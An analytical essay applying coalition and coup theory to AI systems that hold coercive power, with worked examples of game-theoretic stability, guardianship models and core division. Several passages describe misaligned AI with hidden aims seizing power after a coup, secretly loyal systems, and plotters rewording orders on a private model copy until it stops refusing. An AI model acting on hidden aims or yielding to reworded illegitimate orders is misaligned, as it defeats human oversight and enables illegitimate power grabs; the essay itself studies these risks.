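# Self-Enforcing Coalitions and Power-Sharing When AI Systems Hold Coercive Capacity

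## Coalitions that must hold without an outside enforcer

A coalition of power-holders is self-enforcing when no member or group of members gains by leaving, cheating or expelling the others, even though no outsider can make them keep their word. Economists and political scientists developed the theory for human partners such as military juntas, party leaderships and allied states. It applies to AI because these systems may come to supply much of the armed force, surveillance and skilled labour that such partners divide among themselves, and machines change hands in ways that soldiers and officials do not.

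Suppose a government's defence ministry, interior ministry and intelligence service jointly own a large AI system and the force of drones and ground robots it directs. The defence ministry keeps the robots in its depots, the interior ministry runs the data centre, and the intelligence service issues the credentials operators need to give commands. The three agencies have agreed that each gets a third of the computing time and that none will use the force against another. The country has courts, but no judge commands anything that could stop the robots. Why would any of the agencies stay in the coalition and keep to its terms?

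The agencies form a coalition, a group of power-holders who act together and divide what they control. Coercive capacity is the means to force others to comply or to remove them, including surveillance and cyber attack as well as troops and weapons. A member's power is the coercive capacity it could bring to a conflict with its partners, which the models represent as a single number.

The arrangement can break in several ways. The intelligence service could exit, taking its staff and credentials with it. The interior ministry could defect, which means breaching the terms while remaining a member, by quietly running its own jobs on the shared machines at night. Or the two ministries could expel the intelligence service, locking it out and splitting its third between them. Expulsion requires a winning subgroup, meaning one strong enough to impose its will on the rest.

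Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, states that a party stops such an agreement if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. No outsider decides whether someone broke the terms or assesses the damage. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, adds that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement after discovering the violation. That fits a supplier and a customer, but armed partners can do much more to each other than end the agreement, which gives them both stronger threats and stronger temptations.

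A commitment problem arises when a bargain that would benefit everybody fails because the parties foresee that one of them will later have reason to break it. Boix and Svolik (2009) find this problem wherever a dictator shares power with allies. No independent authority can guarantee that they will divide the spoils as agreed, because such an authority would itself be a check on power. The defence ministry is in the same position. Even if it sincerely promises to leave its partners alone, nothing will hold it to that promise when it could gain from attacking them.

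The largest body of evidence on how such partnerships end comes from dictatorships. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders (people from the inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus) removed 205 of the 303 whose manner of exit he could establish, and popular uprisings removed 32. The count leaves out leaders who died in office or handed over power under established rules, so it can't be used as a failure rate for coalitions in general. Svolik also argues that the only effective deterrent against a dictator who grabs more than his share is his allies' threat to replace him, so deterrence depends on whether they would carry it out.

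### Equilibrium, credible threats and patience

Game theorists call a game non-cooperative when the players cannot make binding agreements. Their basic concept for such games is the Nash equilibrium. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech*, which presented the 1994 economics prize to John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, describes it as an outcome in which all players correctly expect what the others will do and none can do better by choosing a different strategy. A self-enforcing agreement must at least be a Nash equilibrium.

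*War and Peace*, Aumann's (2005) Nobel lecture, describes a game in which Rowena divides a prize, evenly or greedily, and Colin simultaneously chooses whether to acquiesce or punish. If he acquiesces, an even division gives each of them 10, and a greedy one gives her 100 and him 1. If he punishes, both get nothing. When they play only once, the only equilibrium is for Rowena to be greedy and Colin to acquiesce, since 1 is better than 0.

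If the same two play every year, Colin can threaten to punish Rowena forever after her first greedy division. She then weighs an extra 90 today against losing 10 a year from next year on. Her choice depends on her discount factor, δ, the value to her today of one unit a year from now. Ten a year forever, starting next year, is worth 10δ/(1 − δ) today, which equals 90 when δ is 0.9. If δ is lower than that, no threat Colin can make will deter her.

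A player's discount factor falls with impatience, but also with doubt that the game will continue. Suppose Rowena's patience alone would give a factor of 0.95, but she sees an 8 per cent chance each year that the relationship will end. Her discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.92, or about 0.87, and she takes the 100. For the three agencies, an approaching war could create the same doubt, and so could a new AI system that one of them expects to build alone.

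Once Rowena has been greedy, punishing her for ever also hurts Colin, who could have 1 a year by giving in, and she may well guess that he will. Selten's refinement of Nash equilibrium, subgame perfection, excludes equilibria that rely on such bluffs by requiring every threat and promise to be worth carrying out when the time comes. Aumann shows how to make the threat credible. Colin punishes Rowena only until her greed has stopped being profitable. Anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn, so if Colin doesn't punish Rowena, she divides greedily. Both players can still lose a lot. With a discount factor of 0.95, wiping out Rowena's gain of 90 takes thirteen years in which neither player gets anything.

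The agencies' threats need the same scrutiny. The interior ministry might threaten to erase the shared AI system if a partner cheats, but this may not be credible, because the ministry would lose its own third too. Promises can also lack credibility. If the two ministries plot against the intelligence service, each will promise to share equally afterwards, but the stronger one will then have nobody left to fear and can break its promise. In a model presented in the survey *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016), this prospect stops the plot, because the weaker conspirator foresees that he would be the next target. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin 2006), which introduced the model, infers from it that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

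Repetition is less of a safeguard here than Aumann's game suggests. The folk theorem, the general result behind the game, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any cooperative outcome, but not that they will reach one. In the game itself, greed every year, with Colin always acquiescing, is also an equilibrium. Nash's condition also covers only changes by one player at a time, whereas expulsion is the act of a group. Aumann's stricter concept, the strong equilibrium, requires that no set of players can all benefit by changing course together. His theorem also assumes that the same players meet year after year. Unlike Rowena and Colin, the agencies can remove one another, and an agency that has been removed can no longer punish the others.

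### Instruments and parties

An AI system that holds coercive capacity may be an instrument that obeys a human member of the coalition, in which case its force counts towards that member's power. It may instead act on aims of its own, which makes it a party that can defect or join a subgroup like any other.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to take over a state, is mainly about AI systems as instruments of people. It describes singular loyalty, where developers openly build a system to obey one person or a small group, and secret loyalty, where a system secretly obeys someone other than its apparent controller. A secretly loyal robot is still an instrument, but the coalition partners have credited its strength to the wrong member.

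The other reading concerns *misaligned* systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. In one scenario from *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), wars among lesser powers make speed and autonomy look more valuable, so governments give military AI more information and more freedom to act, which a misaligned system could use to pursue hidden objectives. The two readings can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. Forethought raises the possibility that plotters stage a coup without realizing that the AI systems they rely on have hidden aims. The coup might succeed for a time, until the systems took power themselves.

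Most of the tests for a stable coalition apply to AI systems used as instruments. If the AI is a party to the coalition, it has to be counted as a separate member, and the humans have to ask what they and the AI could credibly offer each other.

An obedient machine differs from an army because soldiers can refuse orders, desert and change sides. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse the crowds in Bucharest. As Svolik recounts, protests then spread across the country and the army refused to go on using force against the population. Within three days Ceauşescu was a prisoner, and he was executed after a summary military trial. A machine, so far as it obeys at all, obeys whoever controls its training, credentials, hardware and power supply.

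Human soldiers can't be relied on to refuse orders, though. When Bahrain's rulers sent security and military forces against protesters in 2011, virtually all military personnel carried out their orders, according to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center. Its explanation is that subordinates are most likely to comply where commanders have leverage over them, for instance through close monitoring and the capacity to punish. AI surveillance could strengthen that leverage, making human armies more likely to obey well before robots replace any soldiers.

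Automated forces differ even more from human forces in what an attacker gains by capturing them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyber attack on an automated military may give the attacker control of it as well as disable it. An intruder who takes over a drone fleet's command system can use the fleet, while a general who overruns an enemy barracks only gets prisoners to guard. Of the three agencies, the intelligence service owns no robots, but it might still be the strongest member if its credentials are enough to command them. This can matter even when only part of the army is automated. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

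Developers can try to build refusal back into AI systems. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the California Law Review, quotes its passage saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A statement of intent is weaker evidence than an army's conduct under fire. Whoever can retrain a model may also be able to train the refusal out of it, so the safeguard may still depend on who controls the model.

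In April 2025 Forethought reported that militaries designed their AI systems exclusively to follow instructions and left legal compliance to human operators. The systems Forethought fears, which could fully replace soldiers and outperform top experts at planning and cyber attack, were far beyond anything that existed then. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will keep replacing human operators because machines seem faster and possibly cheaper, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave any room for human disobedience. It suggests that nations might do best to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control. Coalition partners seem to have the same interest in keeping humans in control of one another's forces.

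### The order of the tests

The formal models are mostly about juntas, cabinets and states, so applying them to AI is an inference, though a fair amount carries over. Gehlbach and colleagues list four features their models share with work on other weakly institutionalised settings, including international politics: formal rules that may not bind, no higher authority to enforce contracts, violence as a way of settling conflicts, and very unequal information. The three agencies have all four.

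Other assumptions fit AI-based coercion poorly. In the coalition model that Gehlbach and colleagues present, each member has a fixed amount of power, but a robot fleet can pass from one member to another within hours. In a newer survey, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) start from the observation that no dictator rules alone, but a dictator with enough obedient machines might. They also warn against treating a game between a dictator and a subordinate as a description of an actual dictatorship, with its organisations, networks and social relations. Treating an interior ministry as a single actor is a similar simplification, because the minister and the director of the data centre may want different things.

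With those cautions, an analyst would take the agencies' arrangement through six checks.

1. Measure each member's power, and find out whose obedience it rests on.
2. Ask whether any member would do better by leaving with whatever it could take along.
3. Ask whether a winning subgroup would expel the others, given that the survivors must then live with one another.
4. Find out who can seize, hand over or switch off the AI systems.
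5. Ask whether the bargain survives a shift in power, since a member that expects to weaken may prefer to fight early.
6. Ask whether the partners would notice a breach, and whether they could answer it in time.

The order matters because exit and expulsion cannot be judged without some estimate of who would win a fight. The fourth check often means revising the first. If the intelligence service's credentials do command the robots, for example, the defence ministry's original number was wrong. Doing well on one check does not make up for failing another, since a single profitable way out is enough to break the coalition.

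## Measuring each member's power and whose obedience it rests on

The three agencies could start by counting the troops, robots and computers that each could use against the others. Counting everything would overstate some members' power, because much of what armed forces own is of little use against a partner in the same capital. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, a formal study of how rulers keep armies loyal, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) note that submarines and fighter jets may help against a foreign enemy without being much use in a coup. Pensions and payments to civilian contractors also increase a military budget without directly adding fighting strength.

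Everything on the list also needs people to make it work, and some of those people could stop it faster than others. The list for the agencies might look like this.

| Resource | Holder | People who must cooperate | How soon their refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human troops | Defence ministry | Officers and soldiers | At once |
| Robots and drones | Defence ministry | Depot crews and repair technicians | A day for the crews, weeks for the technicians |
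| Armed police | Interior ministry | Officers on duty | At once |
| Data centre | Interior ministry | Engineers on shift, electricity supplier | Hours |
| Command credentials | Intelligence service | A handful of issuing officers | When the current credentials expire |

To turn the list into numbers, the analyst has to know which items depend on which. Suppose the troops count as 40, the police as 30, the intelligence service's own armed staff as 15 and the robots as 60. If valid credentials are enough to command the robots, the intelligence service has 75 against its partners' combined 70 and could overpower them both. If the depot crews must also release the robots, neither the intelligence service nor the defence ministry can use them alone. The defence ministry is then the strongest single member with 40, but it has 115 together with the intelligence service. If the robots can fight for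 two days without the data centre, the interior ministry can stop them only in a conflict that lasts longer than that.

The robots add nothing to either agency alone but add 60 to the two together. Most of the models use a single number for each member, which would not capture this, so the analyst needs a number for every group that might act together.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory concerns the people behind such numbers. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say, at least in principle, in who rules. Within it is a smaller group whose support the ruler needs. The theory calls this group the winning coalition, but "essential supporters" is less likely to confuse here, where a winning subgroup means one that would prevail in a fight.

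The number of essential supporters determines how widely a ruler spreads benefits. Suppose a ruler has 100 to spend and can either divide it among his essential supporters or buy clean water, which is worth 1 to every person in the country. With ten essential supporters, he can give each of them 10 in cash, so he pays them instead of buying the water. With a thousand, he could give each only 0.1, so clean water is the better way to keep their support. Water becomes the better choice above a hundred supporters, regardless of how kind or cruel the ruler is.

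Supporters also have to consider how easily a new ruler could do without them. If a challenger will eventually fill ten places from a selectorate of 10,000, someone who helps him to power has, all else being equal, a one in a thousand chance of keeping a place. With odds that low, the current ruler's supporters stay loyal for modest rewards. Where the essential supporters are a large part of the selectorate, the odds are much better, and the ruler has to offer larger rewards to keep them loyal.

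Automation would shrink the number of essential supporters. A ruler who replaces thousands of soldiers with robots and fifty technicians has crossed the threshold in the example, so paying the technicians privately is now a better way to keep power than providing clean water for everyone. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, sees a similar pattern in the history of democracy. Drawing on earlier research, he argues that elites who needed mass armies gave citizens the vote to compensate them for the risk of dying in war, and that this is why most European universal suffrage laws passed around major wars. Governments that fight with drones would not need to offer this compensation.

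The history supports a weaker conclusion than the theory does. Modern democracy is young, and von Knebel acknowledges that small samples and many possible confounders make it hard to generalise. He also doubts a related explanation, that elites conceded the vote because they feared armed citizens, since countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Citizens who no longer fight may still pay for wars through their taxes. And if autonomous weapons spread widely outside governments, rulers might again have reason to appease people who could revolt.

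Human security forces restrain a ruler independently of voting. Their members come from the population and have relatives in it, so a government that treats people badly enough risks the army overthrowing it or letting someone else do so. Machines weaken that restraint and make it less likely that anyone will refuse an order. Good enough surveillance might even let a government break up a protest before anyone had to decide whether to shoot.

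### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove her. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and many of them have inferred from it that foreign threats make coups more likely, because rulers must build up their armies to meet them. McMahon and Slantchev argue that these scholars overlook how a foreign threat affects the army's own decision about whether to stage a coup.

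The model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses which social group the general comes from, how competent he is and what military resources he gets. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Afterwards an outside threat, possibly a foreign army or a rebellion, attacks whoever is in charge. Ruling is worth 1, and death or prison is worth 0. A loyal general who survives the attack gets *b*, the benefit his group draws from the existing order. Attempting a coup lowers his payoff by *c*, whether or not it succeeds.

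Let *S* be the strength of the general's force (his competence multiplied by his resources), on a scale where the ruler's own guards count as 1, and let *T* be the size of the outside threat. The general defeats the guards with probability *S*/(*S* + 1) and the outside threat with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). Loyalty is therefore worth *b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) to him. To enjoy the fruits of a coup he has to win both fights, so he multiplies the two probabilities and subtracts *c*. He stays loyal if and only if

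*T* ≥ (*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30. With these values, a general of strength 4 who faces a threat of size 1 rebels, because loyalty is worth 0.20 to him and a coup 0.34. If the threat has size 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. The larger threat deters him because even after a successful coup he would have only an even chance of surviving the attack that follows.

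The ruler can work this out too. In the paper's graphs, the general is sixteen times as competent as she is. Against the smaller threat, she would ideally want an army of strength 3, but anything above about 2.2 would tempt him to rebel. She therefore stops there, and her chance of survival drops from 75 to 69 per cent. Against the larger threat, she wants a strength of 4 and he would stay loyal up to about 4.5, so she can arm him fully. As long as both of them know the size of the threat, no coup happens in the model, but preventing one sometimes leaves her with an army that is too weak.

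Coups become possible again when only the general knows how large the threat is. A ruler who is confident that it is small allows him an army of strength 2.2. He stays loyal, but if the threat turns out to be 4, her chance of survival is 35 per cent instead of 50. A ruler who is nearly certain that the threat is large allows him almost 4. If the threat is only 1, he rebels and overcomes her guards about four times in five. On this account, the risk of a coup arises when the ruler thinks the threat is larger than the general knows it to be.

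The general's caution assumes that an enemy doesn't go away when the government changes, which seems realistic. After Mali's army overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, the state still faced a Tuareg rebellion. The statistical evidence is less conclusive. Studies that McMahon and Slantchev discuss find fewer coups during wars and international crises. This fits the model, because a war leaves less room for disagreement about whether the threat is serious, but a simpler explanation is that an army at the front has fewer opportunities to plot. McMahon and Slantchev concede that disagreement about a threat is hard to measure directly.

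In the model, the ruler always appoints the most competent general available and, if she has to, gives him fewer weapons, because she pays for weapons but not for competence. Many scholars think, by contrast, that dictators appoint incompetent officers because such officers are safer.

### An army that stands aside

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can also be disloyal by letting a rebellion or uprising win, much as Romania's army did in 1989. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it may have little reason to save the old one.

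The ruler in this model chooses between a competent military and a personalist one, which fights less well and has no future without him. The military then learns how much it values the ruler and decides whether to defend him, attempt a coup or stand aside. Paine's *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”* gives the payoffs and derives the points at which a competent military switches between these options. If the military stands aside, it gets whatever position the outsiders would allow it. If it fights for the ruler and wins, it keeps what it has under him. If it fights and loses, it gets only part of the position it could have had by standing aside. A coup is worth 1 if the military both ousts the ruler and holds off the outsiders, and otherwise leaves it with the same reduced position.

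An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the outsiders' intentions. Suppose the military values life under the ruler at 0.5, would beat the outsiders with probability 0.6, and would keep half its later position if it fought and lost. Suppose also that a coup has a 0.4 chance of ousting the ruler, and so a 0.24 chance (0.4 × 0.6) of succeeding against both the ruler and the outsiders.

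| The military's choice | Outsiders who would keep most officers on (worth 0.5 to the military) | Outsiders who would destroy the officer corps (worth 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the ruler | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Attempt a coup | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Stand aside | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The army defends the ruler only against radicals and stands aside when his opponents are moderate. Making the moderates stronger doesn't help him. If the army's chance of beating them falls to 0.3, defending him is worth about 0.33 to the army, while standing aside is still worth 0.5. McMahon and Slantchev's result that a grave threat makes the military loyal therefore holds only when the threat is to the officers as well as the ruler. Paine concludes that rulers prioritize competence only in narrow circumstances. When the army would do well under the next government, rulers prefer a weaker force that would lose power with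 them.

An analyst using the first model has to estimate what the commanders know about the threat and what they would gain by ruling, while one using the second has to estimate how they would fare under somebody else. For the defence ministry's troops, both estimates are about particular people, and the number 40 means little until someone has attempted them.

### Guards without a stake

An obedient AI system in the general's place would have no career and no fear of prison. The prize of ruling, the benefit *b* and the cost *c* all describe what a person hopes for or dreads, so they would not affect a system with no aims of its own. In the first example, the ruler could build the force of 3 that she wanted instead of stopping at 2.2. She would also not need a grave threat to keep her guards in line. In Paine's model, an obedient machine would not stand aside to protect its position under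 the next government. The ruler would no longer have to choose between a competent army and a loyal one, because a single force could be both.

These incentives now apply to whoever gives the machines their orders. If a ruler leaves the credentials with a trusted official, that official takes the general's role in the first model and has the strength of the whole fleet. He may be more dangerous than a human general was. McMahon and Slantchev note that ordinary plotters must keep their preparations secret, win over or neutralise the units that are not in on the plan, and worry that accomplices may back out. An official who commands obedient machines has far fewer of these problems. He may also be the person who reads the fleet's reports on the enemy, which would give him the private knowledge that makes coups possible again in the model.

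The ruler could try to avoid this by keeping personal command. Forethought describes how a leader might get such singular loyalty openly. In one scenario, a government facing a hostile power buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders, and there is great pressure to deploy quickly. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations, which can happen without anyone planning a coup.

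Better rules are hard to write because a head of state has legitimate authority, and a robot may lack the facts to judge whether an order is lawful. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what the law is. Forethought expects people to be reluctant to let machines refuse orders based on such judgements. It also thinks military leaders could use AI to help write justifications that the machines would accept.

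Human supporters of a coup carried out with an AI force also have reason to worry. The new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI systems. In selectorate theory's terms, he would then have almost no essential supporters, and a promise to share power would last only as long as he needed the people he made it to. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to withhold help while the ruler still needs it, as the weaker conspirator does in the junta model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

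All this assumes that the loyalty is real. If the machines have a secret loyalty or hidden aims, the ruler may not find out until she gives the order.

### When every guard makes the same decision

Human armies restrain rulers partly because different people decide separately. Suppose a plan needs all ten of a country's regional commanders, and each would obey with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If ten copies of one AI model replaced them, always made the same decision, and obeyed with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten obey would be 90 per cent, even though the average number who obey is nine in both cases.

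The comparison depends on how many commanders the plan needs. If any eight of the ten are enough, human commanders provide them about 93 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the copies do. A plotter who needs only one or two willing battalions would also do better with humans, since some of them will almost certainly go along. The copies still have one advantage for him, which is that they either all carry out the coup or all decline. In a human army there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one commander refuses, and that commander has troops who might fight the others.

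Real systems would fall somewhere between deciding as one and deciding independently. Copies of a model may receive different information, or different instructions from local operators, and so reach different decisions. For an analyst, the number of separate decisions therefore matters more than the number of machines. If the ten systems decided as one in half of cases and independently in the other half, all of them would obey about 62 per cent of the time. If five were copies of one model and five were copies of another, and the two models decided independently, all ten would obey 81 per cent of the time.

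Plotters can also test an order on an AI system before they issue it. Sounding out a colonel is dangerous because he may report the conversation, but someone with private access to a copy of the model can give it the order, see whether it refuses, and reword the request. If each wording had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of two wordings worked would be 99 per cent. This probably overstates the plotter's chances, since a model that refuses for a good reason may go on refusing. But a refusal rate that developers measured with one wording per order could still greatly overstate how often the fleet would refuse a determined commander.

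### How much of this applies in 2026

Nobody has yet replaced an army with automated systems. Von Knebel writes that the introduction of automated weaponry is well under way, citing a 2024 press investigation of Lavender, a system Israel used in the war in Gaza. Lavender marked people as targets, and human officers approved and carried out the strikes. It automated a decisive part of the work, but the force still consisted of people who could have refused. Von Knebel considers it unlikely that drones will entirely replace human defence personnel in the near term, though the works he cites for this date from 2010 and 2014 and are weak evidence about current technology.

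Forethought judged in April 2025 that military AI systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise implies that human operators have not yet been replaced. In a coalition today, then, most of each member's measured power still rests on human obedience, and the two military models apply directly to most of it. Robots like those in the example may soon be used in some units, but it may be a long time before they make up whole armies.

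### Technicians as the new guards

People would still have to build, repair and supply an automated force, and a ruler could come to depend on them the way rulers depend on their guards. Von Knebel notes that skilled people remain a bottleneck in AI development and that countries compete for them, with Chinese firms recruiting chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. An engineer whom a ruler can't easily replace is an essential supporter.

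A technician's refusal may work too slowly to stop a coup. A fleet that loses 5 per cent of its robots every week without repairs would still have 95 per cent of them a week after all its technicians walked out, and about 60 per cent after ten weeks. Such a strike wouldn't prevent plotters from seizing power over a weekend, though it could later bring down their regime if it depended on the fleet for years. The engineers who keep the data centre running have more immediate leverage, unless the robots can operate without it.

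Technicians also might not use their leverage for the public. Fifty of them are few enough to pay off, as the clean-water example showed, and few enough for a ruler to watch closely. A foreign supplier of chips or spare parts is harder to threaten, but it has its own interests, and a ruler who has stockpiled supplies can ignore it for a while.

Forethought doubts that human specialists would stay necessary. It expects AI to take over physical as well as mental work, and cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced. But it also says that robots able to match people at every task still need significant technical progress. Until then, a fully automated army that depends on no humans is a limiting case, and it is more useful for the agencies to ask which specialists each of them could lose and for how long.

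### Machines that a ruler cannot rely on

AI might also make an autocrat less secure. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is escaping legal and political control, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable to this as democratic ones. His argument comes from legal theory, and he does not measure how often governments lose control of such systems. If Veitch is right, a power-hungry ruler would be mistaken to assume that AI beyond the law's control must obey him.

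The example of the ten copies shows what that mistake could lead to. If a ruler has ten human commanders who each obey nine times in ten, all ten will almost never disobey at once. Ten identical machines will all disobey together one time in ten, and possibly more often in an emergency that nobody tested for. A prudent ruler might therefore keep some human regiments, and would then have to go on satisfying their officers.

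For the agencies, this means that 60 is a poor measure of the robots' strength. If the fleet runs on a single model that obeys nine times in ten, its average strength is 54, but in an actual conflict it will supply either 60 or nothing. If credentials alone were enough to command the fleet, the intelligence service would have 75 and outmatch both ministries when the model obeyed, but would have only 15 and be the weakest of the three when it didn't.

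## Checking whether any member would do better by leaving

The agencies' figures so far measure who would win a fight. An agency can also leave without fighting, and to judge whether it would do better by leaving, the analyst has to know how much each group of members could divide among themselves if they left together. Game theorists call this amount the group's value. It includes everything the group could secure by itself with the staff, machines and territory it takes along. A single number makes sense only if members can transfer benefits to one another, as they can with money or computing time. It works poorly when the prize cannot be divided, as with the presidency.

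A division of the coalition's total is in the *core* if every group of members, including each member alone, receives at least as much as it could secure on its own, so nobody gains by leaving, alone or with others. Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of "final settlements" in 1881.

### Three members and a total of 12

Suppose three members earn 12 a year together, any two of them would earn 7, and one alone would earn 2. If each gets 4, they all stay, because a lone leaver would drop to 2 and two leavers would have 7 to share instead of 8. An unequal split of 5, 5 and 2 also gives nobody a reason to leave, though the member with 2 would earn the same alone. No member can have more than 5, because the other two would then have less than 7 between them and would leave.

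Now suppose AI systems take over much of the work that a pair needed the third member to do, so that any pair can earn 9. If each member gets 4, any two have 8 between them and could get 9 by leaving together. Giving two of them more doesn't help. If they get 4.5 each, the third member gets 3 and has only 7.5 combined with either of the others, so that pair would leave instead.

No other split works either. Let the shares be *a*, *b* and *c*. For no pair to gain by leaving, *a* + *b*, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* must each be at least 9. Adding the three conditions counts every share twice, so twice the total must be at least 27. The total must therefore be at least 13.5, but the members have only 12 to divide.

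Leaving would lower the total from 12 to 11, since the pair would earn 9 and the member left behind 2. A coalition can therefore break up even though its members produce more together. Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability, because for any proposed division, some group can do better by leaving. The theory doesn't predict which pair will leave, or when.

If AI also raises the joint total to 15, equal shares of 5 are safe again, because each pair receives 10 and could earn only 9 by leaving. Three equally placed members have a safe division only if no pair could earn more than two thirds of the total and no member alone could earn more than one third. The pair's 7 was 58 per cent of 12, and its 9 is 75 per cent of 12 but only 60 per cent of 15. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray proves more generally that *n* equally placed members have a safe division only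 if no group of *s* could earn more than *s*/*n* of the total. In a coalition of ten, no division is safe if any nine could earn more than 90 per cent of the total without the tenth.

The three agencies are not equally placed. Suppose AI raises the value of the pair formed by the defence ministry, with its robots, and the intelligence service, with its credentials, to 9, while the other pairs stay at 7. As long as the agencies earn at least as much together as in separate groups, a safe division exists if the three pair values add up to no more than twice the total for all three agencies. Here one exists, because the pair values add up to 23 and twice the total is 24. But the agreed equal thirds would fail, because the defence ministry and the intelligence service would get 8 between them when they could get 9 by leaving together. The interior ministry would have to accept 3 or less, perhaps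 with 4.5 for each of the others.

Larger coalitions need a more general test, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley each proved in the 1960s. In this test, the members split their working time among smaller groups, and each group earns its value in proportion to the time it works. A safe division exists if and only if no way of splitting the time earns more in total than the full coalition does. In the example where each pair earns 9, each pair could work half the time. The three pairs would then earn 4.5 each, or 13.5 in total, which is more than the full coalition's 12, so no safe division exists.

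### What the core takes for granted

The encyclopedia entry *Cooperative Games* (2017) defines a cooperative game as one in which groups form on the assumption that players can make binding agreements. That assumption is awkward for a coalition without an outside enforcer, because if three agencies cannot bind themselves, there is no obvious reason why two of them could.

Ray proves that the core stays the same if we count only exits whose own terms would survive further exits, so part of this worry is harmless. Suppose two members leave under a deal that one of them would soon abandon to go it alone. She joined the deal because it offered more than her old share, and going alone is better still, so the original division had already failed the test for single members.

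His proof doesn't cover a leaver who stays in the pair and cheats, or who turns on the other once the third member has gone. If two members must use 1.5 of their 9 to guard against each other, they have only 7.5 to share, which is below the limit of 8. If the joint total already subtracts what members use for guarding but the leavers' total doesn't, leaving looks more attractive than it is. If the coalition still passes the test, we can be more confident in the result.

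The core also assumes, as Serrano notes, that the members left behind cannot stop the leavers from getting their value. Armed partners often could, by attacking or cutting off trade. One common remedy is to assume that those left behind will do as much harm as they can. Ray rejects this assumption, using the example of a market with two firms. Either firm could drive the other's profits to zero, but it has no good reason to. A firm that breaks off negotiations can therefore expect the ordinary profits of competition, and will refuse any agreement that gives it less. If the third agency could credibly threaten to reduce any departing pair's value from 9 to 8, equal shares would be just enough to keep the pair from leaving. If the threat is a bluff, the pair can still get 9 and would do better by leaving.

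### Which side of the comparison AI raises

AI labour makes it easier to leave a coalition when it replaces what a partner used to supply. A ministry no longer needs another agency's analysts, for example, once a model can do their work. But the same model can also make the full coalition more productive, so the incentive to leave depends on which effect is larger. If AI doubled what every group could earn, the proportions would stay the same, and the same members would gain by leaving as before.

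A shared asset is more dangerous to the coalition if members can copy it and leave. Suppose the three members jointly train a model that adds the same amount to the earnings of any group holding a copy. If it adds 3, a lone member could earn 5, a pair 10 and all three 15, so equal shares are just enough that nobody gains by leaving. If it adds 4, the figures are 6, 11 and 16. Each member now needs at least 6 to stay, which takes 18 in total, so no division of the 16 can keep all three, even though the better model raises every group's earnings. A shared data centre that leavers can't take with them makes the coalition more stable, because it raises the joint total without raising what anyone could earn by leaving.

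| Resource | What a leaver keeps | Effect on exit |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) | A full copy, if it had access to all of them | Cheaper, if it has chips to run the model |
| Shared data centres | Those on its own territory | Dearer for everyone except the host |
| Electricity | Its own power stations | Dearer for members that import power |
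| Chips | Those already delivered | Dearer as the old ones fall behind |
| Skilled staff | Those willing to go along | Matters less as AI takes over their work |

The second row means that a data centre's location is part of the bargain, because a member that has the data centre in its capital can keep it after leaving the coalition.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers which governments might build AGI, which it defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. A group of governments could include the whole chip supply chain, but if one country built AGI alone, others might threaten to withhold essential components unless it shared the model's weights. By the same reasoning, a supplier that leaves a joint project reduces what the remaining members can earn. Assigning each group a single value does not capture this loss.

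An agreement that only restricts AI becomes easier to leave each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a country could do with its chips what once took nine times as many. This is one reason the proposal bans some AI research as well as large training runs.

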